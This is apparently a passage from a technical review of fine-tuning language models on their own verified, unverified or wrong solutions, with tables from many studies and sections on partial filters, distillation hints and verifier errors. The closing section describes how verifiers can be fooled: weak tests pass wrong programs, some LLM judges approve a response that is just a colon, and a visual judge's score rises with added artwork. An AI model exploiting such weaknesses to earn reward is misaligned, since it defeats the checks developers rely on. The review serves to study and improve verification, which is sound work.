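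Training on the clean set gained 7.39 points, while training on the strict set in the three-filter comparison gained 5.15, although both sets held 1,300 correct programs. The sets differ in how many programs each training problem contributes, which may explain the gap. If so, the choice of problems affected the gain about as much as replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones.

The game experiment roughly fits the rule. Thirteen of the 67 loosely checked projects passed the strict check, a precision of 0.19. At that precision, the rule predicts a gain of about 0.9 points. The model lost 0.2 points, but 25 test briefs are too few to distinguish the two results.

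Near-correct programs fit the linear rule less well. Under the rule, a set with no correct programs should produce no gain. That holds for the lenient set, but the partial set gained 2.11 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested two filters that accept any program above a threshold, including those that pass every test. With thresholds of a quarter and a half of the tests, 44% and 58% of the accepted programs were fully correct, and both gains were within 0.10 points of the rule's predictions, which would mean the partly correct programs added nothing. But under the same rule, a filter with a precision of 0.58 should trail the strict one by two to three points, and the rebuilt partial filter trailed by only 0.98. That gap is closer to what the rule would predict if each near-correct program helped two fifths as much as a correct one. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the filters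 let through different programs, so the value of near-correct code remains uncertain.

#### A forecast at two solve rates

Zhou and colleagues didn't train on a random, unfiltered sample of the model's solutions, but their rule can still be used to predict the result, because the precision of unfiltered data is the solve rate. The figures below are inferred from the rule, not reported in the paper. They assume that clean data gives a gain of 7.39 points and that the verifier, as in the earlier example, accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

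| Training data, same number of examples | Solve rate 0.2 | Solve rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +1.5 | +5.9 |
| Filtered by the imperfect verifier | +5.1 | +7.2 |
| Filtered perfectly | +7.4 | +7.4 |
| Advantage of the perfect filter over no filter | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The perfect filter's advantage is four fifths of the clean-data gain for the weaker model and one fifth for the stronger one.

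The shares are more trustworthy than the points, because the 7.39 comes from a single small model that solved about a fifth of its test problems. A model with a solve rate of 0.8 would gain a different amount from clean data. The top row is also doubtful, because a model should on average learn nothing from its own unfiltered samples. By the same algebra, training on only failures should have lowered pass@1 in the three-filter comparison by roughly a quarter of what correct programs added, but pass@1 didn't fall. Every model in that comparison also trained on reference solutions, which may have offset the harm and raised all the results by a similar amount. Either way, the difference between filtered and unfiltered data is proportional to precision minus the solve rate, as in the toy model.

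Costello and colleagues' results on GSM8K allow a rough check of the rule with another model and subject. Gemma-2-2B started at 41.9%. If it solved about the same share of the training problems, unchecked data should have given 42% of the 10.6-point gain from checked data, or 4.4 points. The measured gain was 3.2 points, which is lower by about six test questions out of 500. However, the rule does not explain the fall in pass@20.

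### Why equal counts matter

Zhang's filtered model had six times as much data as the unfiltered one, which may have made filtering look more effective than it is. When each model trains on all the data that passes its filter, the model with the cleanest data instead gets the fewest examples and optimisation steps, and usually covers the fewest problems.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered training data on code. To get varied solutions, they ask Qwen3-4B for five solutions to each problem, one after another, each time showing it the earlier attempts and requesting a different approach. They then train the model to write each solution from the problem alone. The standard version uses no filter. For comparison, they retrained the model on only the solutions that passed their tests, and evaluated both versions on problems outside the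 training set.

| Test set | Share of training solutions that passed | pass@1, unfiltered → filtered | pass@100, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 67% | 75.7% → 76.7% | 95.6% → 95.7% |
| MBPP+ | 62% | 65.1% → 67.1% | 88.1% → 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 28% | 32.0% → 33.6% | 69.6% → 72.8% |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python functions, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems. Filtering improved pass@1 by one or two points on all three, but clearly improved pass@100 only on DS-1000. Two thirds of the HumanEval+ solutions were already correct, so under the linear rule filtering could add only a third of the gain from clean data, and a small effect is unsurprising. A larger effect would be expected on DS-1000, but the filter cut the data from 2,500 examples to 689, and Fithian and colleagues did not replace the discarded solutions. Their experiment tests whether filtering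 a fixed batch of samples helps, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't measure the effect of wrong solutions in a training set of fixed size. They also trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

Zhou and colleagues used four training sets to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, again on APPS with eight seeds. One set had 944 correct programs, and the other three were different versions with only 708 correct programs each.

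| Training set | pass@1 relative to 944 correct programs |
|---|---|
| 708 correct, 236 of them repeated | +0.40 points |
| 708 correct | −0.91 points |
| 708 correct and 236 wrong | −2.17 points |

Adding the 236 wrong programs to the 708 correct ones gave the model a third more data but made its result 1.27 points worse. Dropping them also hurts somewhat, because the smaller set means a quarter fewer training steps, but keeping them hurts more. Repeating correct programs to make up the missing steps recovered that loss entirely. A developer whose strict filter leaves too little data can therefore train longer on what remains before loosening the filter. The game experiment supports this. With only eight strictly checked projects instead of 67, the model still launched 11.3% of its projects cleanly, against 8.8% without them.

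Comparing equal numbers of kept solutions leaves out the extra samples a strict filter needs to reach that number. Testing each program takes the same compute whether the developer requires it to pass all its tests or half. In the game task, the strict check accepted about one project in twelve and the loose check nearly all of them. Sets of equal size can also cover different problems. In *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), where a stronger model wrote the solutions, a 14-billion-parameter model learned more from failing programs than from an equal number of passing ones, apparently because the failing programs came from harder problems.

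### Better than unfiltered, or better than no training

Filtered data can beat unfiltered data even when any training makes the model worse, and unfiltered data can look excellent because almost any training would have helped. Two experiments on code, both comparing equal numbers of solutions, each show one of these cases.

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, had CodeQwen1.5-7B write its own programming tasks, its own solutions and its own tests. The model had so far learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and it scored 45.7% on HumanEval+. They selected solutions in four ways:

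| Selected solutions | Number | Share passing the model's own tests | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6% |
| Random | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6% |
| Only failures | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
| Only passes | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

Training only on failures raised the score by 12 points, probably because the model learned to answer an instruction with a program, which it can learn as well from wrong programs as from right ones. The strict filter scored 19.5 points above the starting model but only 3.6 points above random selection, so most of the gain did not come from filtering. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, 3.6 points is six problems. Random selection also beat failures by six problems, whereas a straight line between the scores for failures and passes would put it about three ahead. The ordering agrees with Zhou and colleagues', but the differences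 are too uncertain to test the linear rule.

The model also wrote the tests, so some of the failures were probably correct programs with faulty tests. The gap between passes and failures would therefore understate the gap between correct and incorrect programs. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from the extra 12,000 random solutions, and tripling the unchecked data likewise did not help Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K.

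The opposite case is *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which introduces a method for writing more demanding tests for programming problems. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three sets of 5,000 solutions: one that had passed the new tests, one that had failed them and one chosen at random. All three lowered pass@1 on a set of recent competition problems. The verified set lowered it least and clearly improved pass@5 and pass@10. The random set slightly improved pass@10 but lowered pass@1 even more than the failed set did. Precision can't explain that larger drop, which may be noise, because the random set included correct solutions. The experiment supports filtering over not filtering, but a developer who needed one good answer per problem would have done better not to fine-tune the model on any of these sets.

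### When a looser threshold won

The main evidence against requiring programs to pass every test comes from Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic programs, along with other data, and varied the minimum share of tests that a program had to pass. Minimums between 60% and 80% gave better results than 100% in most of the four programming languages they tested. The training sets were equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

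Two features of the set-up probably explain the result. The programs came from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, so even flawed programs may have taught the smaller model something. A model also wrote the tests, and human experts judged only 21% of a sample of them both correct and complete. About half of the programs that failed these tests passed tests written by junior programmers. A threshold of 0.7 therefore readmits many correct programs that a faulty test had excluded. It also readmits harder problems, which the strict filter tended to remove. In a separate experiment, a training set rich in hard problems beat one rich in easy problems by six points.

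The benefit of a lower threshold also depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult programming benchmark, lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised the score by about one point with the more thorough tests but reduced it by half a point with the simplest ones. Weak tests already let many wrong programs through, and lowering the threshold lets through more.

Gureja and colleagues then compared two models trained on the same problems, about 41,000 of them. One model trained on a solution labelled correct for each problem, the other on a solution labelled incorrect, and the first scored three points higher. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones 5%, so the result is consistent with using some filter but doesn't show whether the threshold should be 0.7 or 1.

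Zhou and colleagues, whose strict filter won, used tests that came with the problems and a model that trained on its own programs.

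## Uses for solutions that fail the check

A strict filter discards most of what a weak model writes. In Zhou and colleagues' game task, it rejected more than 90% of projects, each of which took about as much compute to generate as an accepted one. Researchers have tried to use rejected solutions by cutting them off at the mistake, training on them whole, training the model to avoid them, or showing them to the model as hints. How much this helps depends mainly on which model wrote the failed solution and how close it came to being right.

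### Keeping the correct beginning

A wrong solution often contains several good steps before the mistake. *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (Ni, Inala and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to keep those steps. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model, to solve mathematics problems by writing short Python programs with one calculation per line. During training, the model kept sampling new programs for its training problems. If a program gave the right answer and differed from those already saved, the researchers added it to the training set. If it gave a wrong answer, they looked for the longest opening section that was provably on a correct path.

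One way to find a usable beginning in a failed program is to run it and record the values of all its variables after each line, ignoring the variables' names. If the values after some line exactly match those after a line of a known solution, the rest of the known solution would also complete the failed program from that point, so the beginning is worth keeping.

The candidate that answers 27 for Bella's stamps can illustrate this. Here it is as a program, next to a correct one:

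| Line | Correct program | New values | Failed program | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Copies the numbers from the question | 11, 9, 13 | Copies them in another order | 9, 11, 13 |
| 4 | trucks = 11 + 9 | 20 | trucks = 9 + 11 | 20 |
| 5 | roses = 20 − 13 | 7 | roses = 20 − 13 | 7 |
| 6 | subtotal = 11 + 20 | 31 | answer = 20 + 7 | 27 |
| 7 | answer = 31 + 7 | 38 | | |

The search starts at the end of the failed program and moves back. After line 6, the program contains the value 27, which never appears in the correct program. After line 5, the two sets of values match, so the method keeps the first five lines. It would keep four lines of the candidate that treats "13 fewer" as "13 more", and only the three copying lines of the candidate that sets the number of truck stamps to 9.

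Training on an unfinished solution works because a language model writes from left to right. The log-probability of a solution is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends only on that token and the ones before it. Dropping the last line removes its terms and leaves the others unchanged. Complete training examples also end with a token that marks where the output stops. Ni and colleagues left this token off the saved beginnings so that the model wouldn't learn to stop after counting the roses.

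The model also continued from saved beginnings when it sampled new programs, which made it easier to find complete solutions. The results below are for the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, on held-out GSM8K problems.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference program per problem | 7.4% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Plus the model's own correct programs | 7.6% | 20.5% | 32.3% |
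| Plus correct beginnings of failed programs | 7.5% | 22.1% | 35.0% |

Pass@100 rose by 12.3 points, 9.6 from the model's own correct programs and 2.7 from the beginnings. Neither changed pass@1 noticeably. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with both additions raised its pass@100 from 35.5% to 44.5%. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the same method raised its pass@80 from 27.6% to 36.2%. The small model gained 3.1 points on MathQA, none of them from the beginnings.

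The 2.7 points may overstate the value of the beginnings. Ni and colleagues tested each model at the point in training where its pass@1 was highest. By then, the model trained only on reference programs had overfitted, and its solutions had become much less varied. Its pass@100 had peaked much earlier, and training on self-generated solutions did not raise that peak. A developer who wants many varied attempts per problem could therefore do as well by stopping training sooner.

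Adding the beginnings of programs can also hurt performance. When Ni and colleagues gave more weight to saved programs to which the model already assigned higher probability, adding beginnings cut pass@100 to 18.7%, lower than training on reference programs alone. They suspect that the model then concentrated on unfinished programs. Weighting all saved programs equally avoided this.

Some of the saved beginnings also contain very little. For a GSM8K problem about how much oil Ellie needs for her bicycle if each wheel takes 10 ml and the rest takes 5 ml, the saved beginning only stores the numbers 10, 5 and 2. The other GSM8K example that Ni and colleagues print also only copies numbers. But a MathQA example, about the probability of choosing one student from each of two groups, keeps eight lines with real calculations.

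The method needs a known solution for comparison and a program whose intermediate values are visible. Loops and branches complicate the matching, so Ni and colleagues suggest treating each one as a single step. When the method applies, it removes the mistake before training, whereas partial filters, which keep programs that pass some of their tests, leave it in.

### Imitating a stronger model's wrong solutions

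Training on whole wrong solutions has worked best when a more capable model wrote them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition mathematics problems. An automatic check of the final answers split them into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong solutions. The team then trained copies of several smaller or less trained models on either the right or the wrong solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

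| Student model | Before | Trained on right solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these models and two versions of the training objective, students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain. The gap was also small with a Gemma model as the teacher, with science questions as the training data, and on tests of coding and general knowledge.

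The comparison slightly favors the wrong solutions. The wrong set was 16% larger and probably contained more hard problems, since a teacher makes more mistakes on those. Gureja and colleagues found that hard problems can teach a model more than easy ones. Even so, these differences are unlikely to hide a large advantage for right solutions in every one of these experiments.

#### Why wrong solutions can teach

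Yu and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns how to reason at length, which means breaking a problem into parts, writing out each step and finishing the calculation. A solution can do all this well and still reach a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the teacher multiplies a long chain of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. It spots the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them correctly, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

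Two further experiments support this explanation. The first tested the students on the problems in their own training set. Qwen3-4B-Base had solved 13.1% of these before training, and after training on wrong solutions to them it solved 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached with right solutions. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. The second trained two larger models only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, so they can't have gained much from learning new answers.

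Length alone doesn't explain the gains. Qwen2.5-7B's answers roughly doubled in length, from about 720 tokens to 1,537 after training on correct solutions and 1,583 after training on incorrect ones. But Qwen3-4B-Base gained 24 points while its answers grew by less than 10%.

#### How wrong a solution can be

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared human-written solutions with right and wrong solutions from Gemma-2-27B. These are the results for the smallest Gemma, with 2 billion parameters:

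| Test | Human-written | Larger model, wrong | Larger model, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on the wrong solutions gave better results than training on the human-written ones on all three tests where both exist. Chandra and colleagues think this is because a related model's text is closer to what the student would write itself and so easier to learn from. They report the best test score at any point in training, which inflates every score and makes the two-point lead of wrong solutions on GSM8K unreliable.

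In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Training on correct solutions gave more than twice the score of training on wrong ones with this student, and nearly twice with the other two. Countdown may differ from school mathematics because the difficulty lies in finding one exact sequence of operations, which a failed attempt doesn't contain even if it sets out the search clearly.

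Chandra and colleagues then asked the larger model to write thoroughly bad solutions to the MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right ones. The student scored 23% with no bad solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every solution was bad. It had scored 12% before training, so training only on text with the right form but no sound content made it worse. The ordinary wrong solutions were much better. Chandra and colleagues read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions that had reached the right answer and found four fundamentally flawed.

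*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) paired questions about short texts with right answers and either true or false intermediate steps. All these examples would pass an answer key, so the paper does not provide further support for training on failed solutions. Its results were also mixed. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on false steps and 52.9% after training on true ones. On questions from web searches, it scored 20.3% after false steps and 26.3% after true ones.

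### A model's own wrong solutions

A stronger model's wrong solution can teach the student a better way of working, while the student's own wrong solution only repeats a way of working it already uses. The algebra also predicts that training on a model's own mistakes does harm. That prediction doesn't cover a teacher's mistakes, because the student would not have written them in the same proportions.

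Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written either by a larger Qwen model, which they call the expert, or by the model itself. They fine-tuned a related Qwen model in the same way on mathematics problems that include images. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points.

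| Fine-tuned on | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's right solutions | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Expert's wrong solutions | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Own right solutions | +0.93 | +1.19 |
| Own wrong solutions | +0.47 | +1.25 |

Training on the model's own solutions changed little, whether they were right or wrong. The text tests have only 90 problems in total, so the half-point gap there amounts to less than one problem. Neither kind of solution taught the model much, so the result is not good evidence that wrong solutions are as useful as correct ones. It counts slightly against the algebra, because accuracy did not fall after training on the wrong solutions. But the training was short and may have been too weak to show any harm.

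In other experiments with self-generated data, models also learned little from their own failures once the form was familiar. Failing programs helped Zhou and colleagues' model only if the programs passed at least half their tests. Wei and colleagues' model did improve by training on its own failures, but it was still new to following instructions.

The Qwen3-4B-Base result fits this pattern. Its teacher, Qwen3-4B, is the same model after further training, so the two are the same size and started with the same knowledge. The student still gained 24 points from training on the teacher's failed solutions, because it had not yet learned to write solutions the way the teacher does. After it learned to, training on its own failed solutions would probably have helped much less.

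The same difference affects how a developer should use wrong solutions to make up for a shortage of right ones. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 512 right solutions from its teacher, and it scored 20.4%. Adding five wrong solutions for every right one raised the score to 26.4%, though the benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. Zhou and colleagues, however, got a worse result when they supplemented correct programs with the model's own failing ones.

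### Training the model away from its failures

Failed solutions can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Two influential papers from 2024 did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem. If π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before, DPO gives each solution the score

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The score measures how much more likely training has made the solution, and β sets the scale. The loss for a right solution y₊ and a wrong one y₋ is

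−log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

It falls as the right solution's score rises above the wrong one's.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate verifier with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. In each of three rounds, the generator, a LLaMA 2 or Code Llama model, wrote 16 solutions to each training problem. *V-STaR* fine-tuned the generator on only the right ones, as in STaR. At test time, the generator wrote many solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest.

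V-STaR raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over earlier methods. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model also outscored the untuned 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on GSM8K. Much of the advantage over plain STaR comes from extra work at test time, since V-STaR chose among 64 solutions and the generator alone had one attempt. Hosseini and colleagues therefore also compared it with majority voting and with verifiers trained in a single round on the same number of samples, and V-STaR did better than both. The failed solutions helped the system choose among solutions but did not train the generator, so they don't help when it can make only one attempt per question.

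In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained the generator itself on its wrong solutions. They rejected plain fine-tuning on those solutions, arguing that it would encourage the model to make more errors. They found that simply pairing a right solution with a whole wrong one worked poorly, because results largely levelled off as they added more problems.

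Setlur and colleagues improved on this by finding the step where the solution went wrong. They had the model continue a failed solution from successive steps. The "first pit" is the first step after which these continuations are expected to fail. They cut the solution off there and paired the shortened version with a correct solution. For the candidate that reads "13 fewer" as "13 more", the pit would be the step that gives 33 rose stamps, so the negative example would keep the earlier count of 20 truck stamps and end at the mistake. Ni and colleagues also looked for the point of failure, but they trained on the steps before it, while Setlur and colleagues trained the model to avoid the step itself.

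The "eight-fold" in the paper's title refers to the amount of data. Fine-tuning on the model's own right solutions worked as well as doubling the number of training problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini, and adding the shortened failures worked as well as multiplying that number by eight. The gain in accuracy is smaller than this sounds, because errors fell slowly as the data grew. On GSM8K the error rate was proportional to the data size to the power −0.15, so eight times the data would cut errors by about 27%. On the harder MATH problems the power was −0.05, so the cut would be about 10%. The eight-fold figure also leaves out the many extra samples needed to find the pits.

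Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO now routinely use wrong solutions as negative examples by giving them a negative weight. But this seems to add little, since Xiong and colleagues got almost the same accuracy by fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, once they had corrected for stale samples. This fits the algebra, where solutions marked wrong as a whole make the gradient estimate less noisy but add no new direction. Setlur and colleagues' method does add information, because its extra samples show which step failed.

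Some researchers still see a distinct role for negative examples. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu, Xia and others in which training directly lowered the probability of wrong solutions. This encouraged wider exploration and substantially improved pass@k.

### Failures as hints

On-policy self-distillation, which Adhinarta and colleagues examined, uses a solution as a hint rather than as text for the model to imitate. The student copy of the model sees only the problem and writes its own solution. At every token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher copy, which sees both the problem and the hint.

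Suppose the hint for Bella's stamps is the failed solution ending in 27. The hint supports the correct steps while the student is counting truck and rose stamps. It favors the mistake only at the final sum, and even there the teacher's own knowledge of the problem may counteract it. A model fine-tuned on the same solution would learn every token, including the wrong total.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, applied this without any human-written problems. They gave Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, a list of topics, and it wrote questions along with reasoning and an answer to use as the hint. One filter then kept only questions for which the model reached the same answer again, both in a fresh attempt and on a reworded version of the question. A second filter discarded questions that the student already answered consistently.

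One experiment tested the effect of wrong hints by turning off both filters and replacing some of the answers with wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 37.5% on it before training.

| Share of answers replaced with wrong ones | Fine-tuning on the generated answers | Using them as hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
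| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning lost 5.7 points and ended below the starting model, while the hint method lost 1.9 and stayed 3.3 points above it. The top row probably includes some wrong answers too, because the model wrote them itself. Sick and colleagues also describe replacing only the answers. If they left the reasoning unchanged, it still led to the original answer, which would make the test easier for the hint method.

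#### Where the gain comes from

Their other experiments show that much of this robustness comes from parts of the method that don't depend on the hint. The full method, with both filters on, reached 47.7%. Sick and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Change to the method | MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| Neither filter | 42.7% |
| Only the repeated-answer filter | 45.4% |
| Only the answer as a hint | 44.6% |
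| Only the reasoning as a hint | 45.8% |
| No hint | 40.6% |
| A hint from a different problem | 40.2% |
| No averaging of the teacher's weights | 38.1% |
| Testing the student instead of the teacher | 45.9% |
| 3 rounds instead of 7 | 43.1% |
| 20 rounds instead of 7 | 46.2% |

The method gained 3.1 points without any hints and 3.3 points when three quarters of the hinted answers were wrong. The two runs used different filters, but the comparison suggests that the mostly wrong hints helped about as much as having none. The method tolerates wrong hints partly because it can improve the model without useful ones.

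Averaging the teacher's weights had the largest effect. After each training step, the teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's, so the teacher is a running average of recent students. Without averaging, the method barely improved on the starting model. Moving the weights 20% of the way gave 44.2%, and moving them 1% gave 45.2%. The amount of data mattered less. Using 57 questions per round gave 43.8%, 285 gave the full 47.7%, and 570 gave 46.9%.

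The chosen settings scored highest in every one of these comparisons, which all used the same benchmark as the main result. Sick and colleagues may therefore have tuned the method to that test, and the 47.7% could be a little high. Scores also had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. The ten-point gain applies only when the model answers immediately. When it could reason first, it scored 69.9% before training and 71.1% after.

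Correct hints still have some value. The same small model reached 85.3% on GSM8K when it trained on human-written problems with reference solutions as hints, compared with 80.9% when it generated everything itself. For a larger Gemma model, the two scores were almost equal, at 93.4% and 93.0%.

#### Near-misses from an expert

Radevski and colleagues compared right and wrong hints more directly. They had the expert write three solutions to each problem and used only problems where it had produced at least one right and one wrong solution. They then gave either kind to the teacher as hints, which changed the student's accuracy by the following number of points:

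| Hint | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's right solution | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Expert's wrong solution | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Model's own right solution | +0.83 | +1.02 |

Most of the benefit came from image-based problems that the expert could solve and the original model could not. On these, right hints added 11.8 points and wrong hints added 11.1. Fine-tuning on the same solutions added 5.3 points when they were right and 2.1 when they were wrong.

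To find out why the errors mattered so little, Radevski and colleagues measured the direction in which each hint pushed the student's token probabilities. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On problems with images, the similarity was 0.77 between two different right solutions, 0.72 between a right and a wrong one, and only 0.34 for a solution to another problem. Changing just the final answer of a right solution left the similarity at 0.98. Most of the training signal comes from the steps before the answer, where right and wrong solutions largely agree.

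Part of this agreement comes from the set-up. In 69% of cases, the student's solution reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer, so a wrong answer in the hint had little chance to do damage. On the text problems, even a hint from a different problem produced a push about half as strong as that of a relevant hint. Radevski and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's thinking mode, in line with Adhinarta and colleagues' results.

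The wrong solutions were probably also nearly correct, because the expert had solved each of these problems at least once. If a developer stopped checking hints, some would come from problems the expert never solves, which Radevski and colleagues did not train on. They also didn't test the model's own wrong solutions as hints. Since its right solutions added only about a point, there is little reason to expect its wrong ones to add more.

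## Mistakes by the verifier

A verifier's false positives put wrong solutions into the training data, and its false negatives keep correct ones out. The harm depends on the type of mistake, whether the verifier makes it repeatedly, and whether the developer uses the verdicts to filter data or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### How wrong solutions pass

In programming, most false positives come from weak tests. MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small code model, took those that passed these tests, and ran them against a second set of about 105 tests per problem, which rejected 15.3% of them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) cites a project that multiplied the number of tests by 80 and saw pass rates fall by about 15%. It also reports that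 tests written by language models often miss the bugs people write, because the tests target the errors models tend to make. This is less of a problem when a developer is filtering a model's own programs.

Larger tasks have the same weakness. SWE-Gym is a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, and a model must write a patch that passes the tests written for the original fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found that 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. They could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct, so the true share of wrong patches may be higher. One of the wrong patches, to the data-analysis library pandas, ignored one of a function's arguments.

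Checking against an answer key lets through solutions that reach the correct answer by luck, such as the muddled one that gets 38 stamps. The program that compares answers can also have bugs. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Language models acting as judges tend to accept responses they should reject. In one comparison on competition mathematics, which Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4%. Some judges approve a response that is just a colon. Visual judges can be fooled in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues replaced plain coloured rectangles in video games with artwork, and the art score from a visual judge rose to 1.8 times its previous level, although the games' code stayed the same. Randomly chosen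 artwork raised the score as much as artwork picked to suit the game.

### How correct solutions fail

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, found that 38.5% were correct and differed from the answer key mainly in language, formatting or notation. When such checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Settings also affect how many correct answers a checker accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

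Tests reject correct programs when they require something that isn't in the problem statement. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found such a test in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks. Some called a private function by name, and others required the exact wording of an error message. Among the tasks they sampled for training, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A problem that looks too hard for the model may therefore just have a bad test. On one task, the model went from no successes in eight attempts to seven after the researchers added a sentence stating the missing requirement.

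Model-written tests have this problem too. Gureja and colleagues, whose looser pass threshold beat requiring programs to pass every test, also varied how many model-written tests a program had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by about three points, but requiring three or four lowered it. Each extra test adds another chance that a faulty test will reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, that program passes one test 90% of the time but all four only 66% of the time.

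Improving the tests helped, although adding more of them did not. Gureja and colleagues had a model write tests after seeing a candidate solution and a first set of tests, which raised the final score by three points over tests written from the problem alone. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidates would fail added another point. All these filters kept only programs that passed every test, and the training sets were the same size.

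### Estimating both error rates

A developer can estimate the verifier's error rates by checking a random sample of accepted solutions and a separate random sample of rejected ones. Let y be the yield, P the share of audited accepted solutions that are right, and m the share of audited rejected solutions that are right. Then

solve rate p = yP + (1 − y)m

recall t = yP / p

false positive rate f = y(1 − P) / (1 − p)

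Suppose a verifier accepts 260 of 1,000 candidate solutions, and the developer audits 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. If 69 of the 100 accepted and 3 of the 100 rejected solutions are right, the formulas give a solve rate of 0.20, a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.10.

The audit estimates precision more tightly than recall. Of the 100 accepted solutions checked, 69 were right, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of 0.59 to 0.78. The audit also found 3 right solutions among 100 rejected ones, so all 740 rejected solutions could include anywhere from 5 to 63 correct ones, and recall could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.98. Recall is even harder to estimate for a weak model, because few of its rejected solutions are right and a small audit finds almost none of them.

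The audit also needs a more accurate judge than the verifier, and adding more tests may not provide one. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from one experiment that earned a reward on the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required an unstated convention or timed out. Zhang's first set of rules for identifying the wrong programs had put their share at 68.8%.

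Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk in SWE-Gym by requiring evidence from running code. Two language models first flagged suspicious tests. To confirm a suspicion, a model had to write a different fix that followed the bug report, and the test had to reject it. A passing patch counted as wrong only if a script showed that it broke behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. Two of the researchers then checked a sample without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged tests. The method still depends on a model's judgment that the alternative fix is reasonable.

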